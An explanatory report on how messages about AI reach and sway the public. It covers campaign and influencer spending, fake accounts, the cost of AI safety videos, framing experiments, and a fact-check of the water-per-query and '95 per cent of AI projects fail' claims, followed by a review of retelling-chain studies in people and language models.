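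The makers suspect the second film did less well because people shared it less, its story trailed off, and a new channel's second video is less exciting than its first. It had also been out for three months less, though by then both films were getting few new views. The makers credit the first film's success to its story, cinematic look and presenter, and to repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. They also had help from a newsletter sent to 500,000 people.

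The figures for outside traffic are consistent with people sharing AI 2027 more than MechaHitler. If the figures are percentages of views, about 356,000 views of AI 2027 came from outside YouTube, compared with 30,000 for MechaHitler. But that difference directly accounts for only about 5 per cent of the gap of 6.2 million views. Most of the rest must have come from YouTube's own recommendations and searches, much as the frightening food videos on TikTok depended on its feed. Shared links may have helped by bringing early viewers, whose behaviour YouTube could then respond to. Viewers' opinions of the films' quality don't explain the gap well, since people watched a larger percentage of MechaHitler.

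Critics complained that the film left out caveats. The scenario is a forecast that rests heavily on its authors' judgement, and one critic thought the film implied that most experts agreed with it. Surveys from the time contradict such a claim about experts' beliefs. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to lead to human-level general AI. Progress since then may have changed their minds, but the claim would have been about what experts believed when the film came out.

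Films are also harder to correct than articles. The scenario's dates later changed, but YouTube doesn't let creators replace a published video with a new version. They can cut passages or add a note to the description, which many viewers will never open.

### Campaign money that rarely mentions AI

The AI industry and its investors have spent far more than the campaigners who pay for warnings, though much of the money has gone to elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can accept unlimited donations), opposes rules that it thinks would hold back AI. It had raised about $125.8 million by 29 October 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their firm gave another $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together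 gave $25 million. OpenAI says the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity and that it has no role in the group.

On the other side, Public First Action, which wants stricter safety rules, has received $40 million from Anthropic. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the group had passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Both reports can be true if Anthropic's condition covered only some of its donations, or if the $24 million came from other donors, whom Public First Action doesn't have to name.

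Much of this money went to ads that didn't mention AI, as Koltai often found when examining more than 300 online video campaigns. Groups funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and a Republican in Texas for being a "MAGA warrior". Groups on the safety side also changed what they said about Trump to suit the voters they were addressing. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that most ads by AI super PACs didn't explicitly mention AI, at a time when polls showed that most voters were sceptical of it.

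Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. These sums are therefore a poor guide to how many alarming or reassuring messages people saw.

### What Build American AI paid for

Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, runs ads about AI itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported its launch with a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state rules. By September 2026 the group was telling social media users that "Data centers are not evil" and said it had $50 million in reserve, according to Ecarma's *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (2026).

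That autumn the group spent more than $5 million on television ads in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The Ohio ads claimed that data centres had brought the state over $40 billion in investment and created more than 95,000 jobs. Someone could check these claims against company and employment records if the group explained which jobs it had counted.

The group's online ads, which have the clearest figures for reach, asked people to help America "beat China" and keep jobs at home by leaving their contact details. By early March 2026 the ads had 10 to 12 million views and had cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly 4 to 6 cents a view, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. The group gained at least 500,000 sign-ups, mostly through these ads, at about a dollar each. It called the people on its list "grassroots" supporters, though many may have only filled in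 a form.

At those prices, the 169 million views of Jacob Coxon's first post would have cost $7 to $10 million, less than a tenth of what Leading the Future raised. Money can therefore buy that many views, though not as quickly. This partly answers the newsletter Obsolete, which dismissed claims of organised publicity for Coxon by arguing that if such a campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image.

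Build American AI also paid creators. Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign in Wired after an agency offered her money to take part. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. Agencies then offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested risks. A $5,000 video would need about 100,000 views to match the sign-up ads' price per view.

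The China videos are hard to classify as either alarm or reassurance. In a suggested script, the speaker worries that China might get her children's data, then declares that she is on America's team. An industry-backed group was paying for a frightening message about Chinese AI to win support for American AI.

### Who discloses what

One post in the campaign, by an Instagram influencer with 1.4 million followers, was labeled as an ad but didn't name the sponsor. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* found that someone had later added Build American AI's name. Viewers who saw the original post could tell it was an ad, but not that the sponsor had an interest in AI policy.

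Other posts had no label. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog critical of the industry. The investigation found that shortened links in the posts passed through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI. Most of the articles were friendly to the industry or the Trump administration, though some attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". Only three were cautionary.

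The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns but weaker evidence of who paid for them. One post named Build American AI as a sponsor, but Urban Legend declined to comment, and Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, found no conclusive link to Nvidia. The influencers who backed Nvidia's exports had a combined 14 million followers, but that doesn't measure how many people saw their posts, because many people may follow several of them and a follower may never see a given post.

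Creators who are paid per click have a reason to choose the wording that gets the most clicks, whether or not it is accurate. Those paid a flat fee have less reason to exaggerate, though the sponsor may still supply the script.

Both sides also disclose only some of the money behind their campaigns. Build American AI and Public First Action are nonprofits that can keep their donors secret. Transformer points out that Public First Action presents itself as an opponent of "Big Tech" although its only disclosed donor at the time was Anthropic. Leading the Future has to name its donors, but a campaign-finance group accuses two of its affiliates of hiding where the money goes. The group's complaint alleges that each sent more than 90 per cent of its spending to two Delaware companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

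### Fake accounts

In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 fake accounts that it suspected were Chinese. About 200 of them had posted against American data centres. They claimed that data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and some posted cartoons of operators getting rich at consumers' expense. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach and few details of the evidence against China.

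Even if each of the 200 accounts had got 10,000 views, they would have had 2 million in total, about 1 per cent of the views of Coxon's first post, so they are a poor explanation for nationwide opposition to data centres. A claim can also be true even if a fake account posts it. X called the debate legitimate, and TechRadar notes that real data support many of the concerns about electricity. OpenAI had reported a similar operation in June, in which users who were probably Chinese had ChatGPT write posts against data centres.

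Accounts can also pose as critics of AI. Obsolete reported that Lorenz and the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston had linked Build American AI to two X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent-sounding warnings about AI, including a picture of an assault rifle. If the link is right, a group that promotes AI had ties to an account that made its critics look dangerous. A researcher counting alarming posts about AI would also have counted these.

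### How much attention a dollar buys

Because view counts ignore how long people watch, Abramovitch and Chen proposed the quality-adjusted viewer-minute to help donors compare videos about AI safety:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

The audience score is 1 for average people and higher for more influential people. Fidelity depends on how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

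*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, that makes:

507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes

*Writing Doom* won a $20,000 prize. Using the prize as a stand-in for the film's cost gives about 228 minutes of viewing per dollar. If a donor would trade two minutes of *Writing Doom* for one minute of Miles's videos, the film's fidelity score is 0.5. With the other scores at 1, the result falls to 114 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

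None of the scores measures whether a message is true. A donor can give a false message a high fidelity score if it comes across clearly and the donor thinks it is important. Build American AI could use the same formula, giving videos that praise data centres a positive alignment score and *Writing Doom* a negative one.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good AI safety channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that promoting a video through YouTube ads would buy only about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar. Build American AI's sign-up ads bought about 5 minutes per dollar, if each view lasted 15 seconds. The AI 2027 film produced 525 minutes per dollar at its makers' higher cost estimate, and MechaHitler produced 144.

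However, donors have to choose films before they know which will succeed. Viewers watched AI 2027 for a little over nine minutes on average. If it had drawn only the 15,000 to 50,000 views its makers expected, it would have produced 1 to 3 minutes of viewing per dollar, fewer than the ads. Minutes are also an incomplete measure of what Build American AI got, because it wanted contact details rather than viewing time.

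The results also depend heavily on disputed inputs. One creator complained that Abramovitch and Chen had underestimated the viewing time of his short clips by a factor of ten and overstated his costs. With his corrections, his score rose from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch accepted that some data might be wrong but defended the cost figure because he had counted every creator's unpaid time.

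### Minutes watched and emails sent

The same creator argued in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that viewing time is the wrong measure if donors want people to act. He cited a video by the small channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 per cent. He believed, from conversations with the people involved, that a ControlAI collaboration with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails from that many views would be a rate of 0.14 per cent.

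Others objected that the hundredth minute a viewer watches probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that this effect wasn't strong enough to invalidate the comparison, and that people rarely act on a video of a minute or less but are more likely to act on longer videos and books. He agreed that the real aim was engagement, career changes, protests or letters to government.

His reply gives a reason to value long videos, but no evidence that minutes watched predict action. For a video that asks viewers to email politicians, the number of emails sent is a better measure, though it misses viewers who change careers years later. It also measures belief poorly, since a worried viewer may never write to a politician. The makers of the AI 2027 film acknowledge they have little data on whether it changed what anyone did.

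### Extinction or jobs

Some campaigners think warnings of extinction are a poor way to get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. They recommend talking about jobs, children and relationships instead. Support for rules on these subjects, such as safety tests before release, could then also reduce catastrophic risks.

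An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

Of the six themes, jobs performed best, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it came last in every group.

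Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message can lower the theme's average. In the mental health theme, a message about AI as a therapist did so poorly that leaving it out raised the theme's score to zero, the middle of the scale. The method also measures only relative appeal, so it can't show whether any of the six themes is effective, and participants didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their psychological explanation applies to AI.

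Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who campaign on AI safety, and their paper's stated aim is to mobilise the public. They accept that AI could cause human extinction, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction warnings look weak. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in its own survey, and the paper's results support focusing on them.

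The Siliconversations video "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument, because at least one view in 40 led to an email. But its viewers may have been unusually worried already, and the video made acting very easy. To separate the effect of the theme from the effects of the audience and the request, researchers could randomly assign people to watch a video about jobs or one about extinction, with the same link at the end, and count the emails each group sends.

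## Two numbers: water per AI query and failed AI projects

Minutes watched and emails sent don't measure whether a message is accurate, but two much-repeated numbers about AI, both produced by university researchers, are specific enough to check. One is the alarming claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water to write an email. The other is the claim that 95 per cent of companies' AI projects earn nothing, which may reassure people who fear the technology.

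### From 30 requests to one email

Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and the power stations that supply them evaporate more. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, added the two together for GPT-3, the model family from which ChatGPT grew:

water per request = server energy × (on-site water + overhead × off-site water)

On-site water is what the data centre evaporates per unit of server energy, and off-site water is what power stations consume per unit of electricity. The overhead is the data centre's total energy divided by its servers' energy. One litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as one millilitre per watt-hour (Wh), so with the American averages and 4 Wh per request:

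4 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 16.9 ml

Only 2.2 ml of this evaporates at the data centre. Counting all the water, a 500 ml bottle covers about 30 requests on average, but about 70 in Ireland and 10 in Washington State. Li and colleagues summarised this as one bottle for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where the model runs. A medium-length response meant 150 to 300 words, after a prompt of up to 800 words. They thought 4 Wh was probably too low, because another model of similar size had used 16 Wh in a test.

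In September 2024 the Washington Post published a much higher figure for a newer model, GPT-4. Working with Shaolei Ren, one of Li's co-authors, Verma and Tan estimated in *A Bottle of Water Per Email* that a single 100-word email used 519 ml of water at an average American data centre. The estimate ranged from 235 ml in Texas to 1,408 ml in Washington State, according to *ChatGPT's resource demands are getting out of control*.

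Verma and Tan referred readers to the earlier paper for their method, but its worked example is GPT-3. Under the paper's formula, each watt-hour of server energy uses 4.23 ml of water, so 519 ml corresponds to 123 Wh, or about 144 Wh with overhead. That is close to the 140 Wh the Post gave for the email's electricity. The Post's estimate therefore used the same amount of water per unit of energy as the GPT-3 example, but about thirty times as much energy per request.

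Ren has not published the reasoning behind the 140 Wh. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., and says he is no expert, tried to reconstruct it in *I might have found the specific way*. He starts from a podcast in which Ren said he had scaled up from smaller models, using GPT-4's rumoured size of 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Llama-3-70B has 70 billion. If it needs 5.1 Wh to write an email, a model 26 times as large would need 133 Wh.

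But GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters at a time, which would cut the estimate to about a sixth. Masley also argues that the Llama measurements came from a test set-up 4 to 20 times less efficient than commercial ones, and he found two smaller errors that each inflate the estimate about 1.5 times. Multiplied together, these four factors make the figure 54 to 270 times too high, which leaves 0.5 to 2.6 Wh for the email.

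The reconstruction fits the numbers well, but OpenAI has never confirmed GPT-4's design, and Masley accepts that the errors may overlap. A simpler check is more convincing. A server like those that ran GPT-4 draws about 10 kilowatts, so it would have to spend about 50 seconds on one short email to use 140 Wh. But such servers answer many people at once, usually within seconds.

Later versions dropped more of the conditions. The headline *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) left out GPT-4, the length of the email and the average data centre, though the article restored the first two. A popular TikTok video that Masley describes ended by saying that every prompt uses a bottle. Futurism also reported Ren's estimate that if one in ten working Americans had ChatGPT write an email each week, they would use 435 million litres of water a year.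 Any error in the figure for one email changes this total by the same proportion.

Fadilpasic (2026), in *ChatGPT Just Writing An Email Is Consuming Far More Water*, went back to the GPT-3 research but still misreported it, writing that one medium-sized GPT-3 query needs 500 ml of water, which is 10 to 50 times what Li and colleagues had estimated. Fadilpasic also gives 23 billion litres as the consumption of a single Google data centre, when that was the total for all of the company's own data centres in 2023.

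### Five drops, or a millilitre

Company figures are far lower. In June 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh of electricity and about 0.000085 gallons (0.32 ml) of water, or one fifteenth of a teaspoon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He didn't define an average query or say which uses of water he had counted.

In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh of energy and 0.26 ml of water, or five drops. They calculated the water figure by multiplying the energy used by the machines, about 0.22 Wh, by the 1.15 ml of water that Google's data centres evaporate per watt-hour. The figure excludes water used at power stations.

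Ren objected that Google was "hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *'They’re just hiding the critical information'*. Elsworth and colleagues had called their figure of 0.26 ml orders of magnitude lower than his 50 ml. But 50 ml is the top of the range from the GPT-3 paper, and most of it is water used by power stations. Counting only on-site water, the figures are 2.2 ml and 0.26 ml, which differ by a factor of about eight rather than nearly 200.

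Li and colleagues' American averages make it possible to put all the estimates in the same unit and with both boundaries.

| Estimate, in ml per request | Data centre only | With power stations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, medium-length response | 2.2 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4, 100-word email (Washington Post) | 68 | 519 |
| The same email with Masley's corrections | 0.3 to 1.3 | 2 to 10 |
| Gemini, median text prompt | 0.26 | 1.0 |
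| ChatGPT, "average" query | 0.32, if Altman counted only cooling | 1.4 |

Including the water used by power stations multiplies Google's figure by four and the GPT-3 figure by almost eight. The factors differ because Google's data centres evaporate about twice as much water per unit of energy as the Microsoft data centres in Li's example. TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* cites an American government laboratory's estimate that American data centres accounted for about 12 times as much water use off site as on site in 2023. Applying that ratio to Google would give more than 3 ml, which is probably too high, because the average American data centre evaporates less water on site than Google's do.

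The table also shows how much the water figures depend on the energy estimate. Even counting the water used by power stations, Google's prompt uses about a five-hundredth of a bottle. Masley has pointed out that his corrected on-site figure for GPT-4, 0.3 ml, is close to Google's, but 0.3 ml is the bottom of the range his corrections imply.

Which boundary is right depends on the question. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, told WIRED (2025) that he was increasingly convinced off-site water should not count, because people rarely count it for other industries. However, Google's method would put water use at zero for a research project described in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). The project's data centre evaporated no water, but the power stations supplying it consumed almost 16 million litres.

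Much of the water that power stations "consume" in these off-site estimates evaporates from hydroelectric reservoirs, and would do so whether or not anyone used a chatbot. Masley calculates that leaving it out would cut the GPT-3 figure for Washington State from 47.5 to about 5.5 ml.

Google also reported a median, while Ren's figures are averages. A few very long requests can raise an average substantially without moving the median. Google's five-drop estimate also excludes images, video and model training. Not all company figures are that small. The French company Mistral, which had its Large 2 model independently reviewed, reported 45 ml for a response of about 300 words.

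### The newest figures

Estimates published in 2026 still differ widely. A United Nations University report by Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026), *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, put a text prompt at about 29 ml of water, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. That is more than 100 times Google's figure. Adding the water used by power stations to Google's figure closes only a small part of the gap, so most of it must come from other assumptions, such as the energy per prompt. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a range of 0.3 to 34 ml across models. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, showed that study design choices can change the estimate for American data centres as a whole about 24-fold.

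Google can use little water per prompt and still use a lot in total. Its water consumption rose by 34 per cent in 2025, to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion litres). If a billion people each sent Gemini ten median prompts a day, at 0.26 ml each, those prompts would use just under 1 billion litres a year. Most of Google's water must therefore go to other things, which could include search, video, cloud customers and AI training.

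*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Ren's own group, projects that American data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons a year by 2030, around 1 per cent of what public water systems withdraw. The paper treats this total as modest and focuses on the hottest days, when a data centre may need six times its daily average or more and the local system has least to spare. One developer asked for 6 million gallons a day in Newton County, Georgia, where a water official said "we just don't have the water". The bottle and five-drop figures for AI requests would not help the county decide what to do.

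A popular reassurance omits the same condition. In an opinion piece for Fox News, the heads of an industry group wrote that data centres use less water than America's golf courses. This is true nationally. At 100,000 gallons a day each, the lowest figure WIRED gives, the country's 16,000 courses would use about 580 billion gallons a year. But national totals can't be used to judge whether a data centre would worsen a particular town's water shortage in August.

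### The error in *Empire of AI*

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) contained a much larger mistake. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. She had relied on a government document that labelled the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres (1,000 litres each).

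Masley questioned the number, and Hao investigated, confirmed the error and thanked him publicly. According to her correction (Hao, 2025), Google's environmental filing allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, while the residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The ratio is 1.045, so the book now says that the data centre could use more water than the whole population.

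Masley and Hao still disagree, though by much less. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (2025), Masley puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao uses the maximum Google would have been allowed to draw. She argues that researchers have not agreed on how much to discount that maximum and that companies sometimes ask for more later. "Could use" is accurate for a maximum, but many readers will take it as a forecast. Google dropped the plan after a court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

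Hao also changed a verb in the first edition's claim that AI could "consume" 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water worldwide in 2027. Li and colleagues had projected that AI would *withdraw* that much, and that power stations would return most of it to rivers and lakes. They expected only 0.38 to 0.60 billion to evaporate, so the first edition overstated consumption elevenfold. The distinction is easy to lose even in research. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives 4.2 to 6.6 billion as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally reserve for consumption.

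### How far the bottle and its corrections travelled

Nobody seems to have counted how many times the bottle claim has been viewed. Masley lists 11 outlets and organisations that repeated it, including Fortune, Newsweek and the fact-checking site Snopes. Three of the items date from January and February 2026, more than a year after the Post's article. He also says hundreds of popular short videos used the claim, but gives no totals.

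News coverage gives a rough idea of the audience for the wider subject. Masanet reports that English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water rose from around 8,000 in 2021 to more than 24,000 in 2025, with more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. Some of these will have corrected the claim, and many must have been about local planning disputes. Video may have added less in 2026, since videos about energy and data centres drew only 6 per cent of the views of anti-AI videos in Hall's count.

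The corrections have no view counts either. WIRED covered Hao's, and well-known writers such as Matt Yglesias linked to Masley's main post on AI and water. By July 2026 a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Masley (2026), *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually*, was introducing him as the most influential debunker of myths about data centres. The bottle claim probably reached more people, because it fits in a headline or a ten-second clip while the reconstruction of the 140 Wh figure takes several pages, but this is a guess. Researchers could test it by drawing a random sample of videos that mention ChatGPT and water, then comparing the total views of those that repeat the claim with the total for those that dispute it.

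In an Associated Press poll from September 2026, about 60 per cent of voters supported limits on new data centres and worried about their effect on local water and electricity prices, according to Common Dreams. People can hold that view without having heard the bottle-of-water claim, so the poll doesn't show whether the claim influenced them.

### An experiment on AI's environmental impact

One experiment has tested how such messages affect readers' opinions and whether their source matters. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a favourable text, an unfavourable text or nothing. Each text cited either a scientific study or a news article.

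The favourable text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings. The unfavourable one said that AI in every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave it a slightly favourable 8.5 on average. The favourable text raised the score by about 21 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by about 29.

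The source hardly mattered, since the unfavourable text lowered the score by 30 points when it cited the news and by 28 when it cited a scientist. If the same holds for water, a figure from a newspaper could be as persuasive as one from the researchers who calculated it.

The unfavourable text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and less inclined to use chatbots, while the favourable text changed neither. But the unfavourable text was about AI in general, so it had more bearing on those questions than the favourable text, which was about heating and cooling buildings. The difference therefore doesn't establish that bad news is more powerful than good news.

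Brodeur and colleagues measured opinions right after people read the texts, and did not ask about sharing. The texts covered energy and carbon rather than water. Both also stated the conditions on their claims: the comparison with Ireland began with an "if", and the largest savings in buildings depended on new policies and cleaner power. Without those conditions, the texts might have changed people's opinions more, or made them suspicious.

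### The 95 per cent

The claim about failed projects comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to the report's summary, 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite spending $30 to $40 billion on it.

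The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They warned that the success rates came from interviews rather than company accounts. Five per cent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 16 per cent.

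The 5 per cent figure applied to AI tools built or bought for a specific task. A tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. General chatbots did much better.

| Share of organisations that had … | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into use successfully | 40% | 5% |

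Four in five organisations never ran a pilot of a task-specific tool, so they had no pilot that could fail. Among those that did, a quarter (5 out of 20) succeeded, compared with 80 per cent (40 out of 50) for general chatbots. The researchers left chatbots out of the 5 per cent because they thought chatbots mainly helped individuals and did little for profits. But the summary treats "no measurable effect on profit" as if it meant "zero return", which is a stronger claim.

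Everyday use was also far more common than the headline number implies. Only about 40 per cent of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but employees at more than 90 per cent of them regularly used personal AI tools for work. Time saved this way may never appear in a company's accounts as a return on AI.

On 18 August 2025, Fortune reported in a headline that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The figure in the MIT report was a share of organisations, but the report's summary contributed to the confusion by also describing it as a share of pilots. The next day the Nasdaq fell by about 1.5 per cent, Nvidia by 3.5 per cent and Palantir, which sells AI software, by more than 9 per cent. Many reporters attributed the falls to the MIT figure.

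As with Citrini's memo six months later, investors had other reasons to sell. Altman had just said that they were overexcited about AI, and many were waiting for a speech on interest rates later that week. The falls show at most that the number had an audience on Wall Street, and can't be used to work out how many people read it. Fortune doesn't publish readership figures for single articles, and LinkedIn, where much of the argument took place, doesn't show outsiders how often people saw a post. The research firm Futuriom published a rebuttal, *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, but there is no view count for that either.

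Newer surveys give very different results because they ask different questions. In Wharton's *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), about three in four senior managers at large American firms reported a positive return on generative AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. McKinsey counted all kinds of AI and any size of effect, which is a much easier test to meet than NANDA's, yet 63 per cent of companies still reported no effect on profit. People who shared the 95 per cent figure to argue that AI had yet to pay off for most companies had a reasonable point, although the figure itself was bad.

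Both numbers lost their conditions as they spread, though one made AI look dangerous and the other made it look disappointing. "Ten to fifty GPT-3 responses, depending on where" became "every prompt", and "task-specific tools with a marked effect" became "AI projects". The researchers made this easier by putting a bottle and a round percentage in their own summaries. People can just as easily repeat Google's figure of five drops, which makes AI look harmless, without saying that it leaves out the water used by power stations.

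## How reports about AI change as they are retold

Nobody recorded how "10 to 50 responses" per bottle of water became "every prompt". Researchers can, however, record every step in a retelling chain, where each person passes a message to the next. The two best-known sets of chains show what people tend to drop and add when they pass on news of a risk, though neither set was about AI.

### Chains of people

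*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) describes an experiment with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed triclosan with the second, who discussed it with the third, and so on.

The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the next conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces along the way, and two of these were among the five that remained at the end. The chains also diverged in topic, with one ending on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

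Positive statements disappeared faster than negative ones. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24 per cent of the negative statements but only 11 per cent of the positive ones were left by the tenth conversation. A message that began with equal numbers of each would end up about 69 per cent negative.

Moussaïd and colleagues attribute this to people's own views. Participants who thought chemicals more dangerous tended to pass on more of the bad news, though the correlation was weak. Listeners then moved about 45 per cent of the way from their own view towards the share of negative opinions they heard. If a listener's concern is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 80 per cent of the opinions she hears are negative, her concern rises to 0.4 + 0.45 × (0.8 − 0.4), or 0.58. In simulations of this process, even a neutral message became alarming in a worried group and reassuring in a relaxed one.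 The simulation that best matched the experiment used an average starting concern of 0.65, so the drift towards bad news may partly reflect who took part. Retelling might likewise make a report about an AI test more alarming among people who already fear AI, but more reassuring among people who sell it.

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether dread makes messages change more as they are retold. A dread risk is one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and catastrophic. Human extinction by AI fits that description much better than a chatbot's water use does. The 154 participants formed 14 chains and passed on written messages, half of them about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read a balanced set of articles.

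On average, 74 per cent of the positive or negative statements about nuclear power were negative, compared with 65 per cent for food additives. Only the nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain. However, the difference between the two trends was not significant, so this is only weak evidence that dread makes messages become negative faster.

Each chain had two sixth people, one who saw only the previous message and one who also read the original articles. Reading the originals cut the share of distorted statements from 61 to 20 per cent and led people to add more information. But their messages about nuclear power were still much more negative than the first person's, and not significantly less negative than those of people who hadn't seen the articles. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. Still, someone who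 reads a company's report after seeing ten frightening posts about it may get the facts right but pass on mainly the frightening ones.

Reassurance sometimes spreads better than warnings. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes a network game in which players could signal to their neighbours that they were safe or in danger. Safe signals were more likely than warnings to set off a chain. In the first round with a real disaster, false safe signals spread further than true warnings, although warnings did better in later rounds.

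### Chains of language models

Many people now read news that a language model has shortened or rewritten. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave a model an invented 195-word article about library repairs and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They repeated this for 100 steps and ran the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges were among the first details to disappear, including a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase", and quotations disappeared soon after.

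The chains also moved texts towards moderate certainty. Ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness, and all ended near 4.4. Emotional language also faded, whereas texts in the human chains had become more negative. Readers found the final texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

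A single rewrite can change how certain a finding sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single scientific findings or rewrite them in the style of The New York Times. Paraphrasing changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 per cent of cases, and in the news style two models changed it about 75 per cent of the time. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. This fits the sweetener result if scientific sentences usually start out cautious, because moving them towards a middle level of certainty makes them more certain.

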